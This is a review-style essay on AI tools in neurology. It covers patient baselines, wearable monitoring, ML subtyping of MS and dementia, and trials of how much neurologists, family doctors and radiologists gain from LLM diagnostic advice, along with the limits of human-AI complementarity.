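Neurologists can make a good case that they contribute a memory of how the patient used to be, which a tool does not. A neurologist who has seen a man with Parkinson's disease twice a year since his diagnosis remembers how he used to walk in from the waiting room. She may notice that his voice is quieter and that his wife now answers for him. She makes this comparison without trying, but a tool cannot make it if she gives it only today's findings.

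The argument depends on the patient having such a neurologist, and neurologists are too scarce for many patients to have one. Even in a well-staffed clinic, patients often see whoever is on duty. At a first appointment, the neurologist has never met the patient. The family doctor, not the neurologist, knows what the woman with the numb foot was like before.

Memory is also an unreliable record of a patient's earlier measurements. *Clinician perspectives on OFF periods in Parkinson’s disease* (Ruiz-Martínez, Mondragón Rezola and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 99 Spanish neurologists, who had each seen an average of 65.9 patients in the previous month. The survey did not test their memory, but a neurologist who sees that many patients is unlikely to remember how quickly each one tapped their fingers six months earlier.

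Software can store every score with its date and instantly do the teacher's calculation for any clinician who sees her, but only if she has taken the same test before under similar conditions. A walking speed measured an hour after a dose of levodopa, for example, is not a suitable baseline for one measured just before the next dose. Much of what a neurologist notices is also never recorded as a number. *Twenty-Five Years of AI in Neurology* (2024) points out that electronic records make a patient's data available in different clinics, but that standard templates can lose a clinician's observations and reasoning. For example, a template may record only "Gait: abnormal" for a man who has begun to hesitate in doorways.

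Measurements belong in a record that any clinician can use. The neurologist's advantage is more in noticing things that forms don't cover and in judging what a change means. Knowing the patient for years helps with both, but a good record would give much of the same help to a neurologist who has just met the patient.

### Monitoring between appointments

Devices can collect a baseline that no clinic visit could provide. *On-demand therapies* describes 3,288 patients with Parkinson's disease who wore a movement recorder. The data suggested that 85% of them had OFF periods in the morning, before most of them would see a doctor. *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* reports that models can accurately classify OFF and ON states from sensor recordings of how a patient walks. The usual alternative is a symptom diary, but *Continuous observation of Parkinsonian symptoms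 using symptom diaries & wearable accelerometry* notes that a reliable diary requires a well-educated and very conscientious patient or carer.

These results show that the devices can detect fluctuations, but not that patients do better when their doctors receive the data. A general clinician can also get some of the benefit without a device. *On-demand therapies* reports that a questionnaire of 19 symptoms finds fluctuations more effectively than a doctor's ordinary questions do.

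In a single documented case of epilepsy, monitoring changed a treatment decision. *Value of ultralong‐term subcutaneous EEG monitoring for treatment decisions* describes a woman who reported four seizures in 11 months. Her recorder showed 66 seizure patterns, all from the right temporal lobe, and she had no memory of them. Once she knew this, she chose surgery on that lobe.

Results in a larger group were less encouraging. *Monitoring Antiseizure Medication Change Using Ultra Long‐Term Electroencephalogram* followed 65 adults through 160 changes in drug dose. The recorders captured 2.2 to 3.4 times as many seizures as the diaries, but were not significantly better at showing whether seizures had become more or less frequent after a dose change. This may be because a patient who always misses about half of her seizures still writes down fewer when the total falls. A consistently incomplete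 diary may be good enough for judging whether a drug is working, but it clearly isn't for judging whether a patient is safe to drive. REAL-ASE, a trial with a published protocol, will test the recorders in ordinary practice and estimate whether they are worth the cost.

More data about one person is also not always useful. *More variable circadian rhythms in epilepsy captured by long‐term heart rate recordings* used wearable sensors to measure how much each person's daily heart-rate rhythm varied. Among 119 people with epilepsy, this variation was not related to how often they had seizures. In 56 people with enough data to compare, it did not differ between weeks with seizures and weeks without.

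### Subtypes and similar patients

Another way to deal with variation is to divide a disease into more uniform groups, so that a tool compares each patient only with similar patients. Neurologists already divide MS into relapsing and progressive forms. Researchers have used machine learning to look for better divisions, but they disagree about the results.

*AI-driven reclassification of multiple sclerosis progression* (Ganjgahi, Häring and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 118,000 visits by 8,023 patients in drug trials. Its model described MS as a continuum from an early, mild state to an advanced one. Patients hardly ever went from the early state to the advanced one without first having a relapse or a period of inflammation that showed on a scan but caused no symptoms. In the month after such silent inflammation, a patient had about an 11% chance of being in an advanced state, compared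 with 18% after a relapse. This is a reason to repeat scans in patients who feel well.

*Combined magnetic resonance imaging and serum analysis reveals distinct multiple sclerosis types* (Willard, Puglisi and colleagues, 2025) found two types of multiple sclerosis by combining MRI with measurements of a blood protein that nerve cells release when they are damaged. In patients of one type, the protein rose early, and they developed new brain lesions at 2.4 times the rate of the others. An earlier model that used MRI alone had found three types, so a patient's type depends partly on which tests her doctors ordered. Willard and colleagues accept that their types can be seen as a continuum, since the model assigns each patient to a type only with a certain probability.

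Both groups tested their models on patients from outside the training data, which many such studies don't do, but the predictions are rough for an individual. Ganjgahi and colleagues report a concordance of 0.82, which roughly means that if one of two patients reaches the advanced state sooner, the model gives that patient the higher risk about 82% of the time. The model is therefore good at ranking patients but much less helpful to a woman who wants to know whether she will be walking in ten years. In the study by Willard and colleagues, the disease stage the model assigned to newly diagnosed patients correlated only weakly with their disability (0.16, where 1 would be perfect).

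Both studies had drug company employees among their researchers, and most of the data came from completed trials. Neither study tested whether patients do better when their neurologist knows the subtype.

StateViewer, the Mayo Clinic's dementia tool, matches a patient's scan to those of individual earlier patients rather than to a subtype. A neurologist who has seen few scans of a rare dementia can therefore use scans that others have seen. David Jones of the Mayo Clinic said at a 2026 meeting that the tool also halves the time needed to read a scan (Basile, 2026, *How AI is transforming neurology*). But a patient with an unusual mixture of diseases may have no close match in the database, and such mixtures are common, given the 280 combinations among 1,633 brains. A match with other people's scans also does not show how this patient's brain looked two years ago.

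### The 2024 model for mixed dementia

*AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* (Xue, Kowshik and colleagues, 2024) describes a Boston University model designed to recognise several causes of dementia at once. The study used nine datasets with 51,269 people. The model accepts whatever information is available, including the patient's history, drugs, cognitive tests and MRI scans. It gives a separate probability for each of ten causes, so it can report Alzheimer's disease and vascular damage in the same patient.

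The model's overall AUC for the causes of dementia was 96%. When two causes occurred together, the AUC averaged 78%, ranging from 63% to 97% depending on the pair. The model therefore did worst on mixed disease, the problem that makes the model interesting. The share of its positive results that were correct, averaged across stricter and looser thresholds, was as low as 8% for one pair and never above 60%.

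Twelve neurologists in the study reviewed 100 cases and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 100. The researchers then averaged each neurologist's rating with the model's probability. The AUC of these averages was 26% higher than that of the neurologists alone, and the study became known for this figure. The increase is relative, such as from 70% to 88%. Medical Economics' *AI tool improves diagnostic accuracy for dementia by 26%* described the result as a comparison between neurologists working alone and neurologists assisted by the AI. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment*, a 2026 scoping review, also described the neurologists as using AI assistance.

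No neurologist used the tool in that comparison; a computer averaged their ratings with the model's probabilities after they had finished. The result still shows that the model's probabilities contained information that the neurologists' ratings lacked. The largest gains were in prion disease and brain injury, two of the diagnoses on which the neurologists agreed least. But a neurologist using the tool might ignore the model when it is right or follow it when it is wrong, and averaging scores cannot show how often this would happen.

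The model also needs a reasonable amount of information. Xue and colleagues tested how well it separated normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia in two outside datasets. In a research cohort with about 69% of the data missing, its AUC was 91%. In the Framingham Heart Study, a community cohort with 94% fewer kinds of measurement, its AUC was 68%, and it distinguished mild impairment from normal ageing poorly. The information a family doctor can gather in ten minutes with a short memory test is closer to what the model had in Framingham.

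Xue and colleagues called for prospective studies, which follow new patients forward in time, and told reporters that they planned to test the model in hospitals. In a later conference abstract, *Multimodal AI for Biomarker and Etiological Assessment of Dementias* (2025), Kolachalama, who led the original work, described using such models to estimate whether a PET scan would show amyloid or tau, the two proteins typical of Alzheimer's disease. That could save some patients an expensive scan. The abstract reports no change in patients' diagnoses or health.

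### Patients missing from the training data

A tool can misjudge a patient because its training data included few similar people. This can happen with ordinary clinic patients, since many dementia tools are trained on the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research project with carefully standardised scans. *Alzheimer's disease diagnosis support for brain perfusion SPECT scans* cites a study by Klöppel and colleagues in which a classifier trained on ADNI had an AUC of 96% on the research data but 76% on patients from a memory clinic. Clinic scans vary in quality, and clinic patients often have other diseases or several at once.

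Training on hospital data is an obvious remedy. In *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset*, Leming and Im (2025) trained a model on 183,018 ordinary hospital images from 11,015 patients and obtained AUCs between 82% and 94% on data from other sites. The two studies differ too much to show how much of the loss training on hospital data recovers, but Leming and Im's results at least come from the kind of scans the tool would receive in use.

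Race and education are harder to assess. In the Boston study, every Framingham participant was White. Of the 2,898 people with frontotemporal dementia in the largest dataset, 69 were Black and 73 Asian. Xue and colleagues report that accuracy was stable across racial groups, with an AUC above 94% for the causes of dementia in each. This is reassuring about the model as a whole, but the figure pools all the diagnoses and the common ones dominate it, so the model could do badly on frontotemporal dementia in Black patients without lowering the AUC much.

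Memory tests have a similar weakness, because scores depend on schooling and language as well as the brain. If the population mean of 50 in the teacher's example came from university graduates, a healthy farm worker who left school at 12 might look impaired. Comparing him with his own earlier score would avoid most of this problem, but only if somebody had tested him while he was well, and people who rarely see a doctor are the least likely to have an earlier score.

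## How much less expert clinicians gain from AI advice

Most of the accuracy figures so far describe an AI tool working alone. In a clinic, a doctor reads the tool's answer and decides whether to change their diagnosis, and how much they gain depends partly on what they already know. A subspecialist who treats chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy every week learns little from seeing it on a list, but a family doctor may never have heard of it. Doctors who know the least should therefore gain the most. The studies mostly support this, but several of the gains are small, and few of the participants were general clinicians.

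### One hundred patients with polyneuropathy

De Lorenzo, Moretti and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies*, tested the effect of AI advice in cases from the same group of diseases as the woman's. They drew 100 cases at random from 409 at two specialist centres in Milan. Each patient's diagnosis was unchanged after at least a year of follow-up. Three of the researchers summarised every case in the same order, from the symptoms and examination to the nerve conduction report, the screening blood tests and the family history. They left out the more specialised blood tests, so a reader knew about as much as a neurologist does at a first or second appointment.

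Thirty-six neurologists from ten countries read the summaries on a website. Nineteen were subspecialists from centres dedicated to polyneuropathy. The other 17 were general neurologists, some of whom had specialised in another part of neurology. For each case they gave a leading diagnosis, two alternatives and one test that would confirm the leading diagnosis. They then saw the case again with ChatGPT-4o's answer and could change their diagnoses. They never saw the reference diagnosis.

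| | ChatGPT-4o alone | General neurologists, before and after | Subspecialists, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 65.5% | 63.0%, then 65.4% | 78.1%, then 78.7% |
| Correct diagnosis among the three | 82.0% | 77.5%, then 81.5% | 90.2%, then 90.8% |
| Suitable confirmatory test | 68.0% | 53.0% | 70.5% |

(The paper's text gives the subspecialists' accuracy on the leading diagnosis as 74.0%, but its tables give 78.1%, which is the figure to compare with their later answers.)

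The general neurologists changed their answers in 21.8% of cases and the subspecialists in 9.1%. The general neurologists' gain is statistically significant but small given how often they changed their answers. If all 17 of them answered all 100 cases, they changed about 370 answers and ended up with about 41 more correct leading diagnoses. Many of the changes must have affected only the alternative diagnoses, replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, or replaced a right one with a wrong one.

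The gain was probably small mainly because ChatGPT-4o was hardly better than the neurologists it advised. A general neurologist who copied its leading diagnosis every time would have gained about 2.5 percentage points, and the group gained 2.4. A subspecialist who did the same would have lost more than 12 points. ChatGPT-4o answered these cases in September 2024, and a newer model would probably score higher and give both groups more to gain.

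The AI's clearest advantage was in choosing the confirmatory test, where it scored 15 points higher than the general neurologists and about the same as the subspecialists. Test selection is one of the three areas where the woman's doctor might have a gap. But the neurologists could revise only their diagnoses in the second round, so the study does not show whether they would have chosen better tests after seeing the AI's suggestion.

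The study also had no group that reviewed the cases a second time without the AI. People catch some of their own mistakes when they reread a case, and even a few such corrections could account for a meaningful share of a 2.4-point gain.

### What ChatGPT-4o got wrong

ChatGPT-4o gave 69 wrong leading diagnoses in its two runs through the 100 cases. De Lorenzo and colleagues found that its most common fault was overlooking clinical information in the summary, which it did 25 times. It misapplied or misstated facts 19 times, relied too heavily on laboratory results or past history 16 times, drew vague conclusions 13 times and showed incomplete knowledge of a disease 11 times. It made something up only five times. These counts add up to more than 69, so some wrong answers evidently had more than one fault, although the paper describes the 69 as distinct errors.

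Overlooking clinical information is a serious fault in this field. In earlier work that the paper cites, neurologists could identify the cause of nearly two-thirds of polyneuropathies from the history and examination alone.

Some of the errors could have harmed patients. Some people with nerve damage have an abnormal antibody in the blood that may be unrelated to their symptoms. ChatGPT-4o sometimes gave too much weight to this antibody in patients with chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy, and a doctor who followed its advice might have delayed the right immune treatment. It also missed cases of POEMS syndrome, a condition needing prompt treatment in which a blood disorder damages the nerves and other organs.

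A reader with the same summary could in principle have caught the most common error, because the overlooked detail was in the summary. But the reader would have to know that the detail matters, and doctors who don't know this are the most likely to ask the AI for help.

### Why the result may not apply to family doctors

Even the less expert group in this study were neurologists. They understood terms such as "length-dependent" and "demyelinating" and knew what a normal examination should contain. A family doctor has more to learn from the AI's answer but is less able to judge it. It is unclear from this study which of these would matter more.

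Experts had also written the summaries, so De Lorenzo and colleagues call their result a best-case estimate and advise against routine use of ChatGPT for these diseases. The nerve conduction results were closer to ordinary practice because they came from the original reports, most often from smaller hospitals, with no expert to check the interpretation.

The mix of patients was also unusual. Twelve of the 100 had POEMS syndrome, which is very rare, and only six had nerve damage from diabetes. General neurologists mostly see the common polyneuropathies, so 63.0% does not measure their accuracy in an ordinary clinic, where the AI's advice might add less.

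### Family doctors with a listening assistant

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied conditions closer to general practice in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by an LLM. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and 31 of the 260 consultations were about neurological or neuromuscular disease.

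A computer assigned each case at random to a consultation with or without an AI assistant. The assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. At the end, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

At least one of the doctor's diagnoses was correct in 65% of consultations without the assistant and 75% with it. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, the estimated gain was 12.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 23. The doctor's first diagnosis was correct in 50.8% of consultations without the assistant and 56.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistant added about 35 seconds to a consultation of five and a half minutes.

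Unlike the polyneuropathy study, the trial could test history-taking, because the doctors had to gather the history themselves. An assistant of this kind could prompt a doctor to ask about the other foot. But the simulated patient supplied the examination findings on request, so the trial could not test errors in the physical examination, such as testing an ankle reflex badly and reporting it as present when it was absent.

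Weaker doctors seemed to gain much more. Those in the lowest quarter for accuracy without help gained about 35 points, while those in the top quarter showed no clear change. Doctors also gained more on harder cases, with a gain of about 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and a loss of about 8 on the easiest.

These differences are probably overestimates. The researchers judged a doctor's ability from the same unassisted consultations that they used to calculate the gain, and one doctor had only five. A good doctor who happens to do badly in five consultations will look weak, and then seem to improve a great deal with the AI even if the AI has no effect. The same applies to a case that the few doctors who saw it without AI happened to do badly on. Cusacovich and colleagues treat both results as hypotheses for another study to test.

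The doctors in the comparison group could not use the internet, a textbook or any other diagnostic aid. The 10-point difference therefore measures the assistant's benefit over no help at all, which is larger than its benefit over whatever a family doctor would normally look up. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, as one of its affiliations.

### Headache models

Simple tools are promising for headache because doctors diagnose most headaches from what patients tell them. *Developing an artificial intelligence-based headache diagnostic model* (2023) describes a model trained on questionnaires from 2,800 patients at a Japanese headache hospital. Five doctors who were not headache specialists diagnosed 50 patients, then diagnosed them again with the model's help. Their accuracy rose from 46% to 83.2%.

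That is a far larger gain than in the polyneuropathy study, and there are reasons to doubt that it would hold elsewhere. The reference diagnosis was a headache specialist's opinion, which is what the model was trained to predict. The same doctors judged the same patients twice, again with no comparison group. The model also did poorly on secondary headaches, which are caused by another condition, such as bleeding or a tumour. For a general clinician, missing a bleed is more dangerous than confusing migraine with tension headache for a few weeks.

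*Preliminary External Validation Results of the Artificial Intelligence-Based Headache Diagnostic Model* (Okada, Katsuki and colleagues, 2024) tested the same model on 59 new patients at eight hospitals and clinics and reported an accuracy of 95%. But 56 of the 59 had migraine or headaches from overusing painkillers, which the model counts as one category, so a tool that gave everyone this answer would also have been 95% accurate. None of the patients had a secondary headache, and all of them saw headache specialists, so the study is weak evidence of how the model would perform in general practice.

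One of the model's mistakes shows why a clinician is still needed alongside a questionnaire. A 23-year-old woman reported nausea and vomiting, and the model diagnosed migraine. The specialist found that the nausea was unrelated to her headaches, suspected a stomach problem, and diagnosed tension-type headache.

General clinicians are more likely to have a chatbot at hand than a purpose-built headache model. A 2026 study, *Comparative diagnostic agreement of a supervised machine learning model*, tested both kinds of tool on questionnaires from 1,818 patients. The headache model's agreement with specialists was 0.46 and the LLM GPT-4.1's was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 also detected a smaller share of the secondary headaches. The researchers used it without special preparation, as a busy doctor might, so better instructions or a newer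 model might narrow the difference.

*Desarrollo y validación de Cefalytics* (Martínez Simón, Arjona Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish app for doctors who are not headache experts. The app covers 17 types of primary headache, meaning headaches not caused by another illness, but does not diagnose secondary headaches. Its questionnaire can be completed in under a minute. The part of the app that applies the official diagnostic rules was 93.3% accurate in 1,029 patients. However, the neurologists who had diagnosed the patients also filled in the questionnaires, and no family doctor used the app in the study. A specialist who has already recognised a cluster headache knows to ask about a watering eye, which a family doctor might not think to ask about.

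### Trainees and experts with the same brain scans

Song, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, compared beginners with experts more directly. Three trainee radiologists and two board-certified neuroradiologists looked at MRI images of 127 brain tumours, each with a tissue diagnosis. They gave up to three diagnoses per case, then could revise their answers after seeing suggestions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic LLM.

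The trainees' first diagnosis was correct in 48.0% of cases before they saw the suggestions and 58.8% afterwards. The correct tumour was among their three diagnoses in 62.5% of cases before and 81.1% afterwards, which brought them level with the unaided experts. The accuracy of the experts' first diagnosis hardly changed, from 69.3% to 71.3%, but the share of cases in which their three diagnoses included the correct tumour rose from 80.7% to 90.2%. So the AI's suggestions led even the experts to add correct diagnoses they had missed.

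Part of what the trainees gained came from another radiologist. The LLM had received the images along with a structured report by a neuroradiologist with ten years of experience, who had examined the full MRI scan and recorded the tumour's location, shape, swelling and other features. The trainees saw only selected images on a single slide, with the patient's age and sex. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much the LLM's output depended on the images and how much on the report. A fair test would have given the report to the trainees as well, and some of their improvement might then have come before they saw the LLM's advice.

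The study also had only five readers and, judging by their initials, four of them helped write the paper. They knew the study was about the benefits of AI, which may have made them more willing to accept the AI's suggestions.

### When the AI knows less than its user

Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, tested AI advice on physicians experienced enough to have little need of it. Their randomised trial enrolled 200 patients who had come to a hospital in Haifa for nerve conduction studies and electromyography, which records the electrical activity of muscles. An AI system drafted the report for a physician to revise in half the cases, and a physician wrote it alone in the rest. The same three physicians worked in both groups and averaged more than 16 years' experience with these tests.

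Three other specialists scored the reports from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to the findings and the diagnosis, without knowing how the physicians had produced them. The average was 0.94 in both groups, while the AI's unrevised drafts scored 0.70. Physicians who score 0.94 have almost nothing to gain from a weaker assistant, and the trial was too small to detect a slight improvement.

The physicians gave the system 4 out of 5 for improving the quality of their reports, even though the blinded scores showed no improvement. They gave it only 1.7 each for ease of use and for reducing their workload. It was not built into their reporting software, and its drafts were more than twice as long as the reports they normally wrote. These ratings come from only three people using one awkward system at one hospital.

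The physicians also deleted most of the advice in the drafts, reducing the average number of recommended next steps from 3.5 to 0.5 per report. Physicians working without AI hardly ever recommended any. Some of the AI's advice was generic, such as a weight-loss programme for every patient above a certain body mass index, but the specialists who scored the reports judged very little of the advice irrelevant. A family doctor who receives a report of "axonal sensorimotor polyneuropathy" might well want to know which blood tests to order. The trial measured whether the AI helped the physicians who wrote the reports, but not whether it helped the general clinicians who requested the tests.

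### Knowledge, or a borrowed answer

If the woman's doctor reads "polyneuropathy" on the screen and changes the diagnosis, the accuracy score is the same whether the doctor recognised a disease she had forgotten and checked that it fit the findings, or assumed that the computer was probably right.

When the AI is right, a patient benefits even if her doctor takes the answer without learning from it. When the AI is wrong, that doctor is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence. The doctor is also less prepared for the next patient if the tool is unavailable.

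Most of these studies count correct answers in a way that makes the two hard to separate. The table shows the gain in percentage points for the first diagnosis and for the whole list of up to three.

| Clinicians | First diagnosis | List of up to three |
|---|---|---|
| General neurologists, polyneuropathy | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Subspecialists, polyneuropathy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Family doctors, simulated consultations | 5.6 | 10.0 |
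| Trainee radiologists, brain tumours | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists, brain tumours | 2.0 | 9.5 |

AI advice usually improves the list of possible diagnoses more than the first diagnosis. An unsure doctor can keep her own first choice and put the AI's suggestion second or third, which takes no knowledge. Cusacovich and colleagues defend the longer list because it determines which tests the doctor orders next, which is a fair point for a family doctor who can't confirm the diagnosis on the spot. But each extra disease on the list may also mean an extra test.

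Some of the results suggest that clinicians used their own knowledge. After seeing the suggestions, the trainee radiologists named the right tumour first in 58.8% of cases, compared with 50.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. They could not have done this by always copying the model's first choice, so they must sometimes have kept a correct diagnosis of their own or picked one from lower down its list.

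In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases with or without suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three answers in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

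In 178 cases, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong, so they were not simply copying GPT-5's answers. A doctor may reject a correct suggestion because she has considered it and found it unconvincing, or because she has never heard of the disease and prefers a diagnosis she knows. If the second reason is common, doctors' lack of knowledge limits how much they benefit from a tool meant to make up for it.

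The trial found no significant difference in benefit between kidney specialists and other doctors, or between more and less experienced ones, but it was too small to rule out a difference. GPT-5 outperformed the unaided doctors by so much that nearly all of them could benefit from its advice. The polyneuropathy subspecialists, however, received advice from a model that was less accurate than they were. A doctor's seniority may therefore matter less than how much the tool outperforms that doctor on the cases in question.

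The kidney trial also shows why a comparison group is necessary. The doctors in the AI group gave a first answer before seeing any suggestion, and 25.4% of those answers included the right diagnosis, compared with 37.2% in the group that never had AI. Perhaps they made less effort because they knew that help was coming. The AI seems to have added 32 percentage points when measured from the doctors' own first answers, but 20 when measured against the other group. The polyneuropathy, brain tumour and headache studies all measured gains from the doctors' own first answers.

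A trial that could tell knowledge from borrowing would start by measuring each doctor's ability on a separate set of cases, so that bad luck in the trial itself could not make a good doctor look weak. It would include family doctors as well as general neurologists and subspecialists. All of them would answer every case alone, then look at it again under one of four conditions, which the researchers would assign at random:

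- with no help, to show how much a second look achieves
- with a textbook or an ordinary internet search
- with the AI's list of diseases in random order and without probabilities
- with the AI's usual ranked answer

If the list in random order produced most of the gain, the doctors would mainly have needed reminding of the possible diseases, and could work out for themselves which one fitted the patient. If only the ranked answer helped, they would mainly have been relying on the AI's judgement. The researchers would also make some of the AI's answers wrong on purpose, since doctors who understand the suggestions should accept right ones more often than wrong ones.

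A few weeks later, the doctors would diagnose new patients who had the same diseases, this time without the AI. If those who had used it earlier still did better than those who had not, they would have learned something from it.

Studies of family doctors should use real patients, or actors trained to show the signs, and should record what each doctor does after reading the AI's answer. A doctor who reads "polyneuropathy" and goes back to test the other foot has used the advice well, even if she cannot yet say which polyneuropathy it is.

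## When clinician and AI together beat either alone

Complementarity, which many papers call synergy, means that clinician and AI together are more accurate than either alone. For example, a doctor who goes back to test the other foot because of something she read on the screen may reach a diagnosis that neither she nor the AI would have reached alone. Most trials test only whether clinicians do better with the AI than without it, which is easier to achieve. A doctor who is right half the time on her own might reach 70% by partly following a tool that is right 90% of the time. That is a large improvement, but her patients would have received more correct diagnoses from the tool alone.

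In the studies of AI advice, the trainee radiologists achieved complementarity, because with the AI's suggestions they named the right brain tumour first more often than they or the AI had alone. In the polyneuropathy cases, the general neurologists rose from 63.0% to 65.4%, but fell just short of complementarity because ChatGPT-4o alone scored 65.5%. The subspecialists went from 78.1% to 78.7%, which counts as complementarity, but a gain that small could be due to chance.

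### A simple model of the pair

Suppose the clinician and the AI each name one disease. If both are right, the pair will almost always be right, and if both are wrong, it will usually be wrong. The remaining cases are the ones that exactly one of them gets right, and there the result depends on whose answer the clinician chooses. Let q be the share of those cases in which the pair ends up with the right answer. Then:

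joint accuracy = share of cases both get right + q × share exactly one gets right

If q is 1, the clinician always recognises which answer is right. If q is 0.5, she might as well toss a coin.

De Lorenzo and colleagues do not report how often the neurologists and ChatGPT-4o were both right about the same polyneuropathy case, so the following is only an illustration. It assumes that their errors were independent, meaning that the neurologists were just as likely to be wrong about a case that ChatGPT-4o got wrong as about any other.

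| | General neurologists | Subspecialists |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41.3% | 51.2% |
| Exactly one right | 46.0% | 41.3% |
| Highest possible joint accuracy | 87.2% | 92.4% |
| Accuracy after seeing the AI's answer | 65.4% | 78.7% |
| Implied q | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The general neurologists and the AI are both right in 0.630 × 0.655, or 41.3%, of cases. Exactly one is right in 0.630 × 0.345 plus 0.370 × 0.655, or 46.0%. Perfect choices would have raised the neurologists' accuracy to 87.2%, about 24 points above their unaided accuracy, but they gained 2.4 points. Their q was about 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from choosing at random.

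The subspecialists' higher q of 0.67 was only slightly above the 0.65 they would have had if they had ignored ChatGPT-4o completely. They were more accurate than the AI, so when only one of the two was right, it was usually the subspecialist.

The pair therefore beats both partners only if q is higher than the stronger partner's share of the cases that exactly one gets right. The required q rises as the gap in accuracy between the partners widens. If ChatGPT-4o had been right in 90% of cases and the general neurologists still in 63%, the AI would have been right in 84% of the cases that only one of them got right. The neurologists would then have had to choose correctly in more than 84% of those cases to improve on the AI.

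Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a similar rule for yes-or-no diagnoses, without assuming independent errors. If the clinician never departs from an answer she and the AI agree on, the pair beats both partners only if she is right more often than wrong when she keeps her own answer against the AI's, and the AI is right more often than wrong when she switches to its answer.

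The polyneuropathy illustration is cruder than that because it counts 17 different neurologists as one person. It also leaves out the two alternative diagnoses that ChatGPT-4o gave, one of which could have been right when both leading diagnoses were wrong.

### When both make the same mistake

It is optimistic to assume that the neurologists and ChatGPT-4o make independent errors, because they read the same summaries. If a patient's symptoms are atypical or the summary leaves out a finding, both are likely to make a mistake. In both the Neura study and the Milan ward study, the neurologists and the AI got some of the same cases wrong.

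Shared errors lower the highest accuracy the pair can reach. Suppose the general neurologists and ChatGPT-4o were both wrong in 25% of cases, rather than the 12.8% that independence implies. The maximum would fall from 87.2% to 75%, even with each one's own accuracy unchanged, but the implied q would rise only to 0.55. If the neurologists were wrong about every case ChatGPT-4o got wrong, the maximum would be 65.5%, and their 65.4% accuracy with the AI would mean they had used it almost perfectly. We can't determine q exactly without case-by-case results, but it stays low unless the two shared nearly all their errors, so poor choices are the likelier explanation for the small gain.

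Campagner and colleagues report case-by-case results from seven datasets in other specialties. In each, clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The table shows four of the seven datasets, and its last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Highest possible | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 94.6% | 0.49 |
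| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 79.9% | 0.55 |
| Bowel lesions on video | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 87.0% | 0.69 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 95.1% | 0.86 |

For the bowel lesions, the doctors and the AI were both wrong in 13% of readings, about twice the 6% expected if their errors were independent. Doctors using the AI still did better than either alone, because they chose fairly well between their own answers and the AI's. The X-ray result is the most impressive but the least secure, since it comes from seven orthopaedic specialists and 12 images. In 10 of the 14 readings where the AI and the doctor's first answer were both wrong, the doctor's final answer was right, which the simple formula doesn't allow for.

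Clinicians and AI together beat either alone in three of the seven sets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and Campagner and colleagues suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it. In their data for those four sets, though, clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 86% of the time, but those who were wrong when the AI was right took its answer only 34% of the time. However, the AI in all four sets was simulated, so the researchers chose where it would be wrong, and real software's errors may be harder to spot.

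Shared information can also make a clinician too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. A positive verdict from one of them alone means the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. Two positive verdicts based on separate evidence raise the chance to 83.1%.

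But if the AI has read only what the doctor typed, its agreement largely reflects evidence she has already used. In the extreme case, it adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. The woman's family doctor would be counting the same evidence twice if she treated the tool's list of causes of a trapped nerve as a second opinion, because the list is based on her own faulty note.

### What the experiments found

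*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews, so the researchers expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, as g.

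On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by a g of 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by a g of 0.23.

People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Even so, people improved most over their unaided performance in the second case (g = 0.74).

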